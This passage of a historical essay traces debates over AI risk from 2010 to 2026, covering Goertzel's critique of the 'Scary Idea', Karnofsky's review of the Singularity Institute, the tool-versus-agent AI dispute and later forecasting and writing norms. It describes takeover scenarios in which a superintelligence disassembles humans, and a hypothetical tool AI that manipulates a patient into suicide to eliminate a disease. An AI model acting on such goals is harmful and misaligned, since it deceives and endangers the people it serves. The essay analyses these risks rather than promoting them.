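Sinick also explained that his one-in-a-billion figure was the chance of Yudkowsky building a Friendly AI with a dozen or fewer people, and no help from anyone else, that would then improve itself explosively. The figure did not cover Yudkowsky's advocacy, which Sinick thought might be highly significant. This is a much narrower claim, so a low figure is easier to defend. But Sinick still gave no calculation, and he acknowledged that he should have presented his reasons before his conclusion.

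In February 2014 he added notes to the posts. In the note on the first, he wrote that his picture of the Institute had been somewhat unrepresentative, and that his concerns were legitimate but mattered less than he had thought. In the note on the third, he expressed regret for the post's negative tone. He wrote in both notes that the organisation had changed and the criticisms no longer applied to it.

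### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Goertzel was familiar with the Institute's arguments. In 2008 the Institute and his company had jointly funded the start of OpenCog, his open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of problems people can. He had since given up his title as the Institute's Director of Research but was still an adviser. In October 2010 the Institute's sympathisers swamped his blog with comments saying they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it would not kill everyone. One compared going ahead without being completely certain it was safe to committing the Holocaust.

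Goertzel replied on 29 October with an essay that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published. The "Scary Idea" of the title was the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably cause human extinction. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear logical argument for this claim. So he put together an argument with four premises from conversations and scattered texts.

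| Premise | Goertzel's opinion |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to people | Reasonably plausible, but he was not convinced |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them | Doubtful; values have always changed and already take many forms, so they seem fairly robust |
| Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely and people could hardly stop it | Possible, with unknown odds, but very unlikely before an AGI has plainly matched a highly intelligent person |
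| A hard takeoff from a design that nobody has proved safe would very probably lead to an AI that does not respect people's right to exist | Unknown; it depends on features that experiments with early systems will reveal |

He agreed that the conclusion made sense for anyone who accepted the premises. He also accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, as could nanotechnology and biotechnology. But "pointing out that something scary is possible", he wrote, is very different from having an argument that it is likely. The distinction matters for what the Institute's supporters were asking for, because a possibility is a reason for care and research, but only a high probability would justify telling a whole field that its success would kill everyone.

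He doubted that anyone could meet the demand for proof. A proof about a computer program applies to the real world only if the assumed physics is right, and physicists revise their theories. Nobody knows how to turn "safe" or "friendly" into a precise mathematical goal. He also suspected that any system with high general intelligence and realistic computing power would be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

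His alternative was to build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers, game characters and robot servants, and study their ethics as well as their abilities. People could then work out a theory from the results and decide what to do next, knowing much more than they did in 2010. He worried more about malicious people using early AGIs than about a hard takeoff. He also saw harm in waiting, since advanced AGI could cure diseases that were killing people every day.

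### The replies to Goertzel

Paul Crowley, who had spent the start of the year looking for a serious critic of cryonics, posted extracts from the essay on LessWrong under the title *Ben Goertzel* (2010). Three days after the essay was published, another post appeared on the site, titled "What I would like the SIAI to publish".

Much of the discussion was about Goertzel's suggestion that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. One reader answered that the space of possible minds obviously contains every combination of intelligence and empathy. A commenter disagreed, arguing that an AI without empathy would miss out on cooperation with humans, which could benefit both sides indefinitely. The commenter considered it unintelligent to give up such a huge long-term gain for a small immediate one. Someone asked how much empathy the commenter had for an *E. coli* bacterium.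 The answer was none, because nobody can cooperate with a bacterium in that way. Those who agreed with the first reader thought a superintelligence would see people in exactly the same way.

The next argument for cooperation came from economics. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still benefits from hiring one, because she can't perform surgery while she is typing. An AI that cannot do everything at once might need people for the same reason.

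Vladimir Nesov, a regular on the site, pointed out that the principle compares trading with a partner to ignoring that partner. It leaves out the option of taking the partner apart and using the materials to make something better, which a superintelligence might be able to do to humans even though employers can't do it to secretaries. Another commenter added that trade has to be worth the trouble, and an AI might waste more resources waiting for a slow human answer than it would spend doing the job itself. These are sound objections to the claim that trade guarantees safety, but they assume an AI powerful enough to take people apart without effective resistance, which is again the premise about hard takeoff.

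Another participant accepted the Scary Idea because it seemed to him to be happening already. He said that political parties pursue campaign funds, corporations pursue money without creating value, and nobody seems able to stop them, although none is as intelligent as an educated person. He asked how people would restrain something smarter. Another reader urged him to write this up, ideally for the Institute to publish. A third replied that cultures and political systems could equally count as superhuman, and that people are better off than they were a hundred years ago.

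Goertzel's first premise has the same fault as Yudkowsky's antiprediction. One commenter wrote that the space of minds contains every combination, but that some of the weird ones carry much less weight. This is a better objection than Goertzel's own, because it would hold even if intelligence and empathy were unrelated.

Readers also disputed Goertzel's claim that Bostrom, like Hanson and Kurzweil, rejected the Scary Idea. Someone cited a paper in which Bostrom warned against assuming that artificial minds would resemble human ones. Someone else replied that Goertzel urged caution too, and that the real question was whether Bostrom thought projects like OpenCog would probably end the human race. Bostrom does not answer that question in the cited passage.

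Goertzel's concessions give the Institute's side its best reply. He could not confidently estimate the odds of a hard takeoff, and he had no strong sense of whether one would turn out well. Suppose the probability of a takeoff is between 10 and 50 per cent, and so is the probability that it would turn out badly if it happened. The chance of disaster is then between 1 and 25 per cent. That is too low to support the Scary Idea as he defined it, which requires disaster to be "highly likely", so his criticism of that claim stands. But it is far too high to dismiss as speculation, and not knowing the odds is no reason to expect them to be small. His doubts about provable safety do not help his case either, because building an AGI is more dangerous if nobody can prove it safe.

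His plan also depends on AI progressing gradually, the premise he was least able to support. Studying artificial toddlers will give people time to learn only if progress from there is gradual, as he expected, but he offered no more evidence for this than the Institute had for the opposite. He also wanted to keep open the option of pausing AGI development after the experiments because of the risks, but later in the same essay he wrote that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress.

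## GiveWell's review and the Institute's published answers, 2011 to 2016

Goertzel had to assemble the Institute's argument himself before he could disagree with it. The Institute began to publish its own version in 2012 under Luke Muehlhauser, who had started there as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell soon proved a more demanding reader than the critics of 2010. He had interviewed the staff, read most of the Sequences and argued for weeks by email with one of the Institute's donors. In May 2012 he posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky 2012) on LessWrong, explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute.

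### The Institute writes its case down

In a comment under the review, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since September 2011. Until then the Institute had no strategic plan and no list of the research problems it was working on. People who wanted to learn the basics of AI risk had to read either the Sequences, which ran to more than a million words, or an academic chapter by Yudkowsky. By May 2012 the Institute had a board-approved strategic plan, monthly progress reports, a list of open problems and a plain-language introduction called "Facing the Singularity". He expected more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined.

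He also went back to Goertzel, in a written dialogue published in two parts in 2012. They began by agreeing that AGI was likely this century, that it could destroy humanity, and that a good result would take careful effort. So the quarrel of 2010 was narrower than it had looked. They still disagreed about how likely a very capable AI was to end up with goals that left no room for people, which Goertzel wanted to settle by experimenting with early systems.

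The main paper was "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", which Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote for an academic collection. They argued first that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. Their second claim was that, if it comes, there is a good chance that vastly more capable AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. Their third was that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would do enormous good. They had no model that predicted when human-level AI would arrive. They explained why such forecasts tend to fail, then listed what might slow progress, such as computing no longer getting cheaper, and what might speed it up, such as better algorithms and larger datasets. They based the second claim on the advantages of software over brains, since people can copy software, edit it and run it on faster machines.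 They based the third on Omohundro's argument that most goals give an AI a reason to acquire resources.

The chapter was much closer to what Kruel and Goertzel had asked for, because it set out its premises in order and gave references. But it didn't specify how likely the premises were. The first two claims together come to 64 per cent if "substantial" and "good" both mean 80 per cent, but to 4 per cent if both mean 20 per cent. In a comment printed with the chapter, Hanson argued that the worry had little to do with AI as such, because faster change sharpens the conflict between any generation and its descendants, whether or not the descendants are machines.

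In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) addressed another premise Goertzel had doubted, that human values are complex and fragile. They used thought experiments from moral philosophy, and evidence from psychology and neuroeconomics, to argue that people cannot easily specify what they want. This supports the claim that values are complex more strongly than the claim that they are fragile, because an approximate description of values that are hard to specify might still preserve them.

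In 2008 Yudkowsky argued for a hard takeoff from an equation that did not separate fast growth from slow, and a commenter pointed out the gap. Yudkowsky returned to it in 2013 in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". He called the missing quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much additional thinking ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He looked for evidence in the evolution of human brains, the history of computer hardware and the progress of chess programs.

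The evidence is hard to interpret. Natural selection turned an ape's brain into a human one with no obvious sign that each improvement was harder to find than the last, which suggests good returns. In chess, each doubling of computing power has added roughly the same number of rating points, so steady progress has required exponentially more hardware. That looks like poor returns, although the same number of points gives a player the same advantage at every level. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curves and say which ones history rules out. He left most of that work undone, but a critic could now argue about a defined quantity. Yudkowsky's text on the subject appears in his and Hanson's book of the 2008 debate.

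### How earlier forecasts of AI had done

One of the 2010 commenters had asked what method the Institute used to predict technology and whether it had ever worked. Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala, of the Singularity Institute, partly answered this in 2012. They started with 257 predictions about AI that the Institute had collected, going back to 1950. Of these, 95 included an estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each estimate to a single year.

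More than a third of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions did not differ noticeably from other people's, and the forecasts that had already failed looked much like those still open. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke, that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths so that it can save them, and found no support for it. They were not surprised that the experts did badly, because experts tend to judge well when they get quick feedback on their mistakes, and someone who forecasts AI 20 years ahead gets none until it is too late to learn much.

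The sample is biased, since a person who expects AI in 300 years is less likely to publish a date. But the result counts against anyone who confidently names a year, including people in the Institute's own circle, and it fits the wide uncertainty in Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper. It also doesn't support people who are sure that AI is far away, because they have no better record of prediction.

### The interviews of 2011

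Karnofsky's review grew out of two conversations. In February 2011 he interviewed Jasen Murray and other staff, and told them he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that unfriendly AI could end humanity, but he doubted that their particular work would help. The Institute was spending about $500,000 a year, and he saw little he considered impressive, meaning something many people had tried and few had managed. He suggested that a group with rare insight into AI should be able to produce a successful speech recognition or translation program along the way. The staff answered that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI might be dangerous. They also admitted they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had started a programming language called Flare and dropped it when he decided it was the wrong problem.

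Both sides rejected the idea that an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation. The Institute's staff did not press for a recommendation because they had no immediate plans for more money. They mentioned that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had become a donor after spending several days around San Francisco looking for a good rebuttal of the Institute's ideas and finding none.

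*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records a call on 10 May, which Dario Amodei joined, and emails until late June. Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought this assumed too much, because there might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what people expected, and their attempts to defuse it might be the thing most likely to set it off. Karnofsky imagined a group of people who know nothing about bombs while a bomb squad may or may not be on its way. He thought they should do something else, since their suggestions would be no use to the squad.

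Most of the emails were about a kind of AI that Karnofsky thought more likely than the one the Institute feared, a planning program that only reports its results. Towards the end, Tallinn summarised Karnofsky's view as he understood it. Karnofsky put a probability above 99 per cent on the combined claim that the first AGI would be such a program, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a different sort of AGI. Tallinn put the probability below 10 per cent because the claim had "too many ANDs", and probably below 1 per cent given the rest of the evidence. Karnofsky replied that the summary was not exactly his position but might be close enough. For three conditions to have a 99 per cent chance of all holding, each must average about 99.7 per cent, so Tallinn had found a real weakness. A year later Karnofsky made the same complaint about the Institute.

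### A perfect check that would still fail

Before publishing the review, Karnofsky showed a draft to several people, including Amodei, Kruel and Sinick. Muehlhauser also read it and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about the Institute's past competence, or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". Karnofsky printed this response at the top of the review and counted it in the Institute's favour.

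Karnofsky did not claim to have shown that the Institute's work was worthless, because he thought its arguments were too vague for anyone to do so. In his view, each objection had several possible answers, and the Institute had never said which it would defend. Muehlhauser accepted that the arguments were often vague, but replied in July that writing out hundreds of arguments and responses takes a lot of time and money. He said Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence would need two years or more and still cover only a small part of what the two institutes had worked out in conversation. This explains why so much was unwritten, but donors couldn't assess arguments made only in private conversation. In October 2013, in a *conversation about MIRI strategy* with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky said he still needed to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps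 on Facebook for the first draft.

In the first of his three main objections, Karnofsky supposed that the Institute had built an AI far more powerful than people, with a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He thought there was still a more than 90 per cent chance that switching it on would turn out about as badly as switching on an unfriendly AI. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this.

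Karnofsky argued from an analogy and an intuition. He quoted the LessWrong member Wei Dai on cryptography, where after decades of practice experts still prove a system secure and then discover that the proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of "secure". Karnofsky thought this understated the danger, because the programmers might write down exactly the values they meant and find that those values were catastrophic, or the AI might have good values but a mistaken picture of the world. In his experience, complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them, and this one would depend entirely on an untested theory.

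Muehlhauser agreed that the problem was very hard and gave more reasons. For instance, an AI's values might change for the worse when it revises its ideas about what the world is made of, and the best available researchers might not be clever enough. But he thought that unless Karnofsky had a safer alternative, the objection only showed that Friendliness research could reduce the risk by a limited amount, which the Institute had always said.

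Yudkowsky objected to the number in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky 2012), asking what Karnofsky knew in advance that 100 careful experts would all miss. He argued that human wishes are complicated, but the brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions, so there must be a finite number of traps. He also denied relying on proof for safety. He said that a proof that an AI's goals stay stable as it changes itself makes success possible, but most of the safety has to come from proving the right thing.

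A finite problem can still defeat nearly everyone who tries it. If a design depends on 100 separate decisions, and the experts get each one right 98 per cent of the time, the chance that they get them all right is

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13,

which is close to Karnofsky's figure. A commenter made a similar point about Google's Chrome browser, which hackers had recently broken into by chaining 14 bugs together. With only ten such decisions, though, the chance of success is 82 per cent. Nobody knew how many there were, so Karnofsky's 90 per cent put a number on a feeling, as Yudkowsky had advised people not to do in 2008.

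### Tools and agents

Karnofsky proposed an alternative he called tool AI. His standard example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user free to ignore it. Both kinds of AI first work out which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it with its likely consequences and some alternatives. If a programmer can separate choosing an action from carrying it out, as in most existing software, they can leave out the second step.

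Karnofsky thought an AGI that ran as a tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent. It could even help people work out how to build a Friendly agent, making the Institute's earlier theory unnecessary. It bothered him that the Institute seemed to assume AGI would be an agent. Muehlhauser and Salamon had written a sentence or two about machines that only answer questions, and had cited a paper that treated such a machine as an agent locked in a box. Omohundro had made goals part of his definition of AI. Karnofsky concluded that by encouraging people to build agents, the Institute was more likely to increase the danger than to reduce it.

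Tallinn had already raised the most practical objection, that turning a tool into an agent takes only a short "master" program that keeps asking the tool what to do next and then does it. His example was a program that asks which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky granted that this was probably possible, but replied that Google Maps does not drive anyone's car unless the owner connects the two, which he called "neither easy nor tempting" to a reasonable person. He was more afraid of a malicious person using a tool to take over the world, and he thought such a person would not bother with Friendliness theory.

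Yudkowsky focused on how the tool works internally. Even Google Maps uses shortcuts instead of checking every possible route, so its answer depends on the search method as well as the goal, and the method matters more when the problem is much harder. Mathematicians and programmers took 30 years to show that 20 moves are enough to solve any Rubik's cube, and they had to invent new algorithms to do it. A tool that outperformed them would have to do original research.

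The program then has to explain its result to the user. If a chess computer recommends a move and someone asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. A DNA sequence proposed as a cure for cancer may be impossible to check by hand. Rewarding the program for explanations that people understand and that turn out to be accurate might solve this, but it would also give the program a reason to influence those people. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells the patient that death is certain and close. It predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which would end the disease at no cost.

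That is a strong answer to the claim that a tool has no reason to manipulate anyone. But it assumes that the program chooses its words for their effect, and Karnofsky had specified a display that works by fixed rules. In the comments he tried to be more exact, using AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A program would calculate AIXI's best plan, print it by a fixed method and answer questions about the plan's effects. People would adjust the program until the plans looked safe, and only then carry one out by other means.

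Yudkowsky replied that the scheme failed at the first step. AIXI predicts its sensor data using a huge collection of programs that nobody can interpret. A user can therefore ask it to maximise a pattern in that data, but not something in the outside world, such as a patient's health. He considered this problem unsolved even for a very simple goal in a toy universe. Unlike the 2010 quarrels, this exchange produced a proposal specific enough to fail for a stated reason. The proposal failed as a way of using AIXI, but some other design might still work as a tool.

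His explanation of why the Institute had not discussed tools before was weaker. He pointed out that prominent AI researchers had proposed many other solutions, and that nobody could expect the Institute to have answered them all. He also noted that much software acts without asking, from factory robots to share-trading programs. But Karnofsky was complaining about an assumption in the Institute's own argument, which the Institute ought to have defended whether or not anyone famous had challenged it.

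### A scenario with too many steps

Karnofsky's third objection was that the Institute's scenario needed a sudden jump to AGI. If specialised programs kept improving instead, people would have much better tools for thinking about AGI by the time it arrived, and theory written in 2012 would be useless. He compared the work to designing Facebook before the internet. He also thought "intelligent" and "friendly" might always go together. Programmers judged how intelligent Siri was by how much it helped people, so a successful AGI might have helpfulness built in. He gave a probability of over 90 per cent that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

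Combined with Karnofsky's first figure, this leaves a probability of less than 1 per cent (10 per cent of 10 per cent) that Friendliness theory would both matter and work. That is not tiny by the standards of Pascal's mugging. One per cent of 7 billion people is 70 million expected lives. Karnofsky's case against donating therefore depended on his low opinion of the Institute and his belief that its work would do harm if it had any effect.

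Muehlhauser answered with a broader claim. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they will not necessarily do what people like, that research can improve the odds, and that people should start on it now. His argument did not depend on a fast intelligence explosion. For example, if the hardware for AGI is ready long before the software, the first working program could become ten billion programs as fast as people can copy it. He also wrote that the Institute wanted specialists who could judge which research would still matter as AI changed, and that it did not want to bet on one design.

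This version of the argument for AI risk is much harder to reject, though all four of its steps still have to be true. However, it is a weaker case for supporting the Institute. Karnofsky replied that a group with a narrow task can name its rivals and let people check its results, whereas a group that aims broadly to reduce risk has to convince donors that its people are exceptional.

### Whether this was the right organisation

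Karnofsky thought most of the Institute's supporters would rather hear his whole opinion of it than a polite version. Muehlhauser answered most of Karnofsky's points one by one.

| Karnofsky's complaint | Muehlhauser's answer |
|---|---|
| The Institute exists partly to raise awareness, yet argues its case badly | Partly true; clearer papers were appearing |
| Few impressive people endorse its specific claims | Generally true; it had not tried very hard to get endorsements |
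| It avoids tests that could show it was failing | It should test itself where it can, but commercial products would be a distraction |
| It believes without good evidence that its people are unusually rational | They probably are more rational than most, but had often overestimated it |
| Staff spend their time on blog posts and rationality training | A research team needs supporters and a few million dollars a year first |
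| Someone stole $118,803 in 2009, when the budget was $541,080 | It had won judgments to recover much of the money, and several people now watched the accounts |

The theft came to 22 per cent of that year's budget. Muehlhauser was blunter about the past than Karnofsky had been. When he took over and phoned the Institute's advisers, most said that it had never asked them for advice. The remedies for many of its problems, such as a donor database and proper bookkeeping, were in *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. Yudkowsky wrote that the improvements had required more funding than the Institute had received in previous years. Muehlhauser disagreed, writing that the obstacle to many of them had been "a gap in general rationality", not a lack of money. Yudkowsky explained that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded, and that the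 money had kept it going until it could hire Muehlhauser.

One commenter worried that if the Institute had ignored standard books on running a charity, it might also be ignoring the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Another, who had watched other charities take years to learn the same lessons, thought this was ordinary behaviour for a young one. Both could be right, but an ordinary record is poor support for a claim to exceptional rationality.

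Karnofsky advised donors who cared about human extinction to set their money aside in a fund for later use, partly because he thought withholding it would push the Institute to improve. Muehlhauser replied that improvements cost money and that withholding donations would prevent them. His own list of free or cheap reforms weakens this argument, although hiring researchers did cost money. Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of official response. He received fewer than 14,000, thanked the Institute, and did not change his recommendation.

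### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Four years later, Karnofsky (2016) described in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* how he had gone from being sceptical about the dangers of advanced AI to advocating funding for work on them. By then he was at the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell, and he announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that it would make the subject a major priority that year.

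His longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, shows how much his earlier view had depended on experts' silence. In 2012 he assumed that any important subject has a community of qualified experts. Since hardly any endorsed the Institute, he thought they must have strong objections that they had not bothered to publish, and the difference between tools and agents was his best guess at those objections. Crowley had drawn the opposite conclusion from the silence of cryobiologists, but neither man could tell from silence alone whether the experts had examined the question.

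Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the Institute's questions, or afraid of seeming unserious, and had no particular argument against taking them seriously. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky thought it made much the same case as the Institute, more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it, but it won a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 convinced him that researchers had no hidden objections. He now believed that no field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought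 about the question more than Bostrom and some staff at MIRI, as the Institute was now called.

Technical progress also changed his view. He had expected people to be able to follow an AI's reasoning, but deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on data, produced systems whose workings are very hard to understand. He had also thought tools would be at least as easy to build as agents, but in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, an agent may be easier to build. He still saw some potential in tools but thought the approach would more likely prove impractical.

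Karnofsky had also misjudged the people at MIRI. A January 2014 *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* helped persuade him that MIRI's main staff did not rely on tiny probabilities. They expected to be able to argue for a chance of at least 1 or 10 per cent. He also thought MIRI had become better run and more focused. He shared a house with someone who had worked at Bostrom's institute, and he considered whether his changing social circle had influenced him, but judged it a minor factor. He is not the best judge of that influence, though most of the evidence he lists is public.

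He came to agree that the danger deserved attention, but he kept several of his criticisms. He still thought it unwise to act on an idea just because it seems logical and has no obvious flaw, and he believed that many people concerned with AI risk gave too little weight to testing ideas in practice. He no longer considered such tests essential, however, because he had read about philanthropists and scientists who succeeded largely by reasoning. He also rejected the argument that anyone who cares about future generations must prefer speculative causes to GiveWell's recommended charities, and he did not withdraw his doubts about the Institute's technical work. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) records a grant of $500,000 despite reservations about the research. Its technical advisers thought MIRI's programme had limited potential compared with other approaches,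 and agreed that it was unlikely to be useful if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years. One reason for the grant was that MIRI had recognised the problem of AI values early.

AI systems commonly work as agents in 2026, but the large language models of the early 2020s did little except respond to prompts. They could still write, translate and program, so Karnofsky was right that a very general ability could arrive first as a tool. Developers then built roughly what Tallinn had described, a loop that prompts the model for the next step and carries it out. Karnofsky had expected people to wait until they were very confident that this was safe. Muehlhauser had warned in 2012 that even if the first six teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent, because agents are more powerful. Most of the leading companies ended up building agents because customers wanted systems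 that could do the work for them.

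## How the community came to state its reasoning, 2009 to 2026

Kruel, Goertzel and Karnofsky had all asked the Institute to write its argument down. From 2009, people on LessWrong and at organisations close to it also took up several smaller habits, meant to show readers how strongly a writer believes something and why. In the record, only one of these habits can be traced to the quarrels, and only partly.

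### Predictions and bets

The community's earliest habit was scoring its predictions. On 14 October 2009, Yudkowsky's *Track your calibration* announced PredictionBook, a website built by the software company Tricycle Developments. Users enter a claim, a probability and a date by which the answer will be known, and the site then shows how well calibrated they are. Yudkowsky hoped people would challenge each other to put predictions on record. He admitted that Michael Vassar, then the Institute's president, had predicted attendance at that year's Singularity Summit better than he had.

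He foresaw that good short-term questions would be hard to think of, and that discouraging results would make people stop. In *PredictionBook*, a LessWrong thread about the site, one user gave three reasons for not starting: they didn't think in numbers, they expected to do badly for a very long time, and they could just as well keep a text file at home. The site still collected more than 8,000 topics.

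It takes many predictions to judge how well calibrated someone is. A perfectly calibrated person who makes 20 predictions at 70 per cent will typically get between 12 and 16 right, a success rate of 60 to 80 per cent. Narrowing that margin from ten points either way to three takes about 200 predictions.

A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Fatebook, a later tool of the same kind, therefore also reports the Brier score, the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who always says 30 per cent scores 0.21. One who says 90 per cent on a quarter of days and 10 per cent on the rest, and is perfectly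 calibrated at both probabilities, scores 0.09.

Bets add a penalty for being wrong, and they force both sides to agree on what would settle the question. In the 1990s Hanson proposed that scientists bet on their disputes. In January 2017 Yudkowsky made a bet with Bryan Caplan, the economist who had doubted Hanson's case for cryonics. Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid $100 up front, because Yudkowsky could not collect after the world ended.

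The terms show less about each man's beliefs than they seem to. If Caplan could have earned 3 per cent a year after inflation, his $100 would have grown to about $147 by 2030. The bet therefore favours him if he puts the chance of survival above 147/200, or about 73 per cent. Many people who worry about AI would put it that high too, so taking the bet hardly distinguishes him from them. Yudkowsky got the use of the money for 13 years.

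### Notes at the head of a page

The note known as an epistemic status began with a blogger who wrote as muflax. In *Epistemic State* (last changed 3 September 2011), muflax explained that he kept changing his mind. He did not want to delete old texts, but without a label readers might think he still endorsed them. So he marked each one as believed, partly believed or not believed.

Gwern Branwen adopted the idea, as he says in a passage quoted in *Belief*, a page on another personal site that uses such labels. He replaced most of muflax's tags with an eight-term scale from "certain" to "impossible", adapted from a list for intelligence analysts. Scott Alexander then turned the label into a sentence or two in his own words, mostly to warn readers that a post was speculative. Other bloggers copied him, and some used the space for jokes.

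In a good note, the writer says how confident they are and what that confidence is based on, such as an afternoon's reading or ten years in the field. The note also lets them write bold prose. After readers complained that a post sounded surer than she was, the blogger Sarah Constantin said she found it harder to think while choosing words that people would find modest enough.

Writers may use the note to excuse weak work. *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* openly admits that its author started using such notes as a hack to publish half-baked ideas. *Belief* defends the practice on the grounds that publishing something normally implies that the author believes it, which discourages people from posting odd or unfinished thoughts, some of which are valuable. That defence is fair for a personal blog but weak when the author is asking for donations, since readers may remember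 the argument and forget the note.

The journalist Ezra Klein raised a subtler problem on a podcast. Readers who see "60 per cent" attached to 5,000 words of aggressive argument may conclude that the author is "super rational and self-critical" and trust the argument more. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested stating instead where an argument is most likely to fail, for example by writing that the case for working on AI depends on a fast takeoff, which the author thinks is 60 per cent likely. This is better, because someone who doubts a fast takeoff can then judge how much that doubt weakens the argument.

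Some LessWrong members disliked the phrase "epistemic status". One pointed out that a writer can delete those words from a note and lose almost nothing. Someone replied that the phrase means more than a confidence level. That is true, but "I spent an hour on this and would not bet on it" tells readers how much work the writer did and how confident they are, and a newcomer can understand it without a glossary.

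### Finding what a disagreement turns on

Double crux, a method for two people who disagree, comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which grew out of the Institute's training camps. Anna Salamon, who had calculated lives saved per dollar in 2009, was one of several people who experimented with it. Duncan Sabien wrote CFAR's published explanation, which appeared on LessWrong as *Double Crux* on 2 January 2017.

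Two people who disagree about a claim, A, look for another claim, B, on which they also disagree and which would change either person's mind about A. In Sabien's example, A is that schoolchildren should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. The person who believes A would drop it if B turned out false, and the other would accept it if B turned out true. Each first lists their own reasons in private, to avoid copying the other, and they define their terms with a specific case. If they can't test B, they look for a testable claim that underlies it.

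The cryonics estimates from the bus show how this differs from finding the largest disagreement. Jim put the overall odds at 1 in 5. If he had accepted Kaufman's 5 per cent for preservation in place of his own 65, they would have fallen to

1/5 × 0.05/0.65 ≈ 1/65,

which is worse than the 1 in 33 that Kaufman needed to sign up, so by that standard Jim should have changed his decision. But Kaufman's other doubts were enough to keep him out whatever he thought about preservation. Preservation was a crux for one of them only, and an evening spent on brain chemistry could not have brought Kaufman round.

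Long conjunctive arguments often rest on many reasons, such as eight of which any five would be enough. Sabien advises people in this position to admit it and carry on as best they can. A LessWrong commenter suspected that the crux itself contributed little, and that the method helped mainly by giving people something to do other than win. In the CFAR handbook version of *Double Crux*, Sabien gives the technique's epistemic status as "Preliminary/tentative".

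### "Reasoning Transparency" and the norms of 2023

Luke Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 to join GiveWell, whose co-founder had written a severe review of the Institute. He was at Open Philanthropy by 1 December 2017, when he set out his advice on writing in *Reasoning Transparency*. He wrote that a reader's main question is "How should I update my view in response to this?" He advised writers to help answer it by opening with a summary linked to the details, showing which considerations matter most, and saying how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it.

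Muehlhauser accepts many kinds of support, including vague impressions from conversations, provided the writer says which kind it is. In a report on insomnia, he had guessed that developing a better way to measure sleep would cost $2 million to $20 million, but added that his cost figures came from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten. In the same report he called his list of systematic reviews "fairly complete". A footnote explained that he was 70 per cent confident he had missed fewer than five that met certain conditions, so readers can check the claim by searching for more.

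One of Muehlhauser's examples is closer to the old quarrels. Open Philanthropy had written that there was no clear way to build an advanced AI agent that avoids all the problems of control, and that it could not easily summarise its reasons, which came from reading and many informal conversations. Muehlhauser presents this as good practice, and it is more honest than giving a weak reason in place of the real one. But Kruel would still have had no argument to examine, and so would have been no better able to judge the claim.

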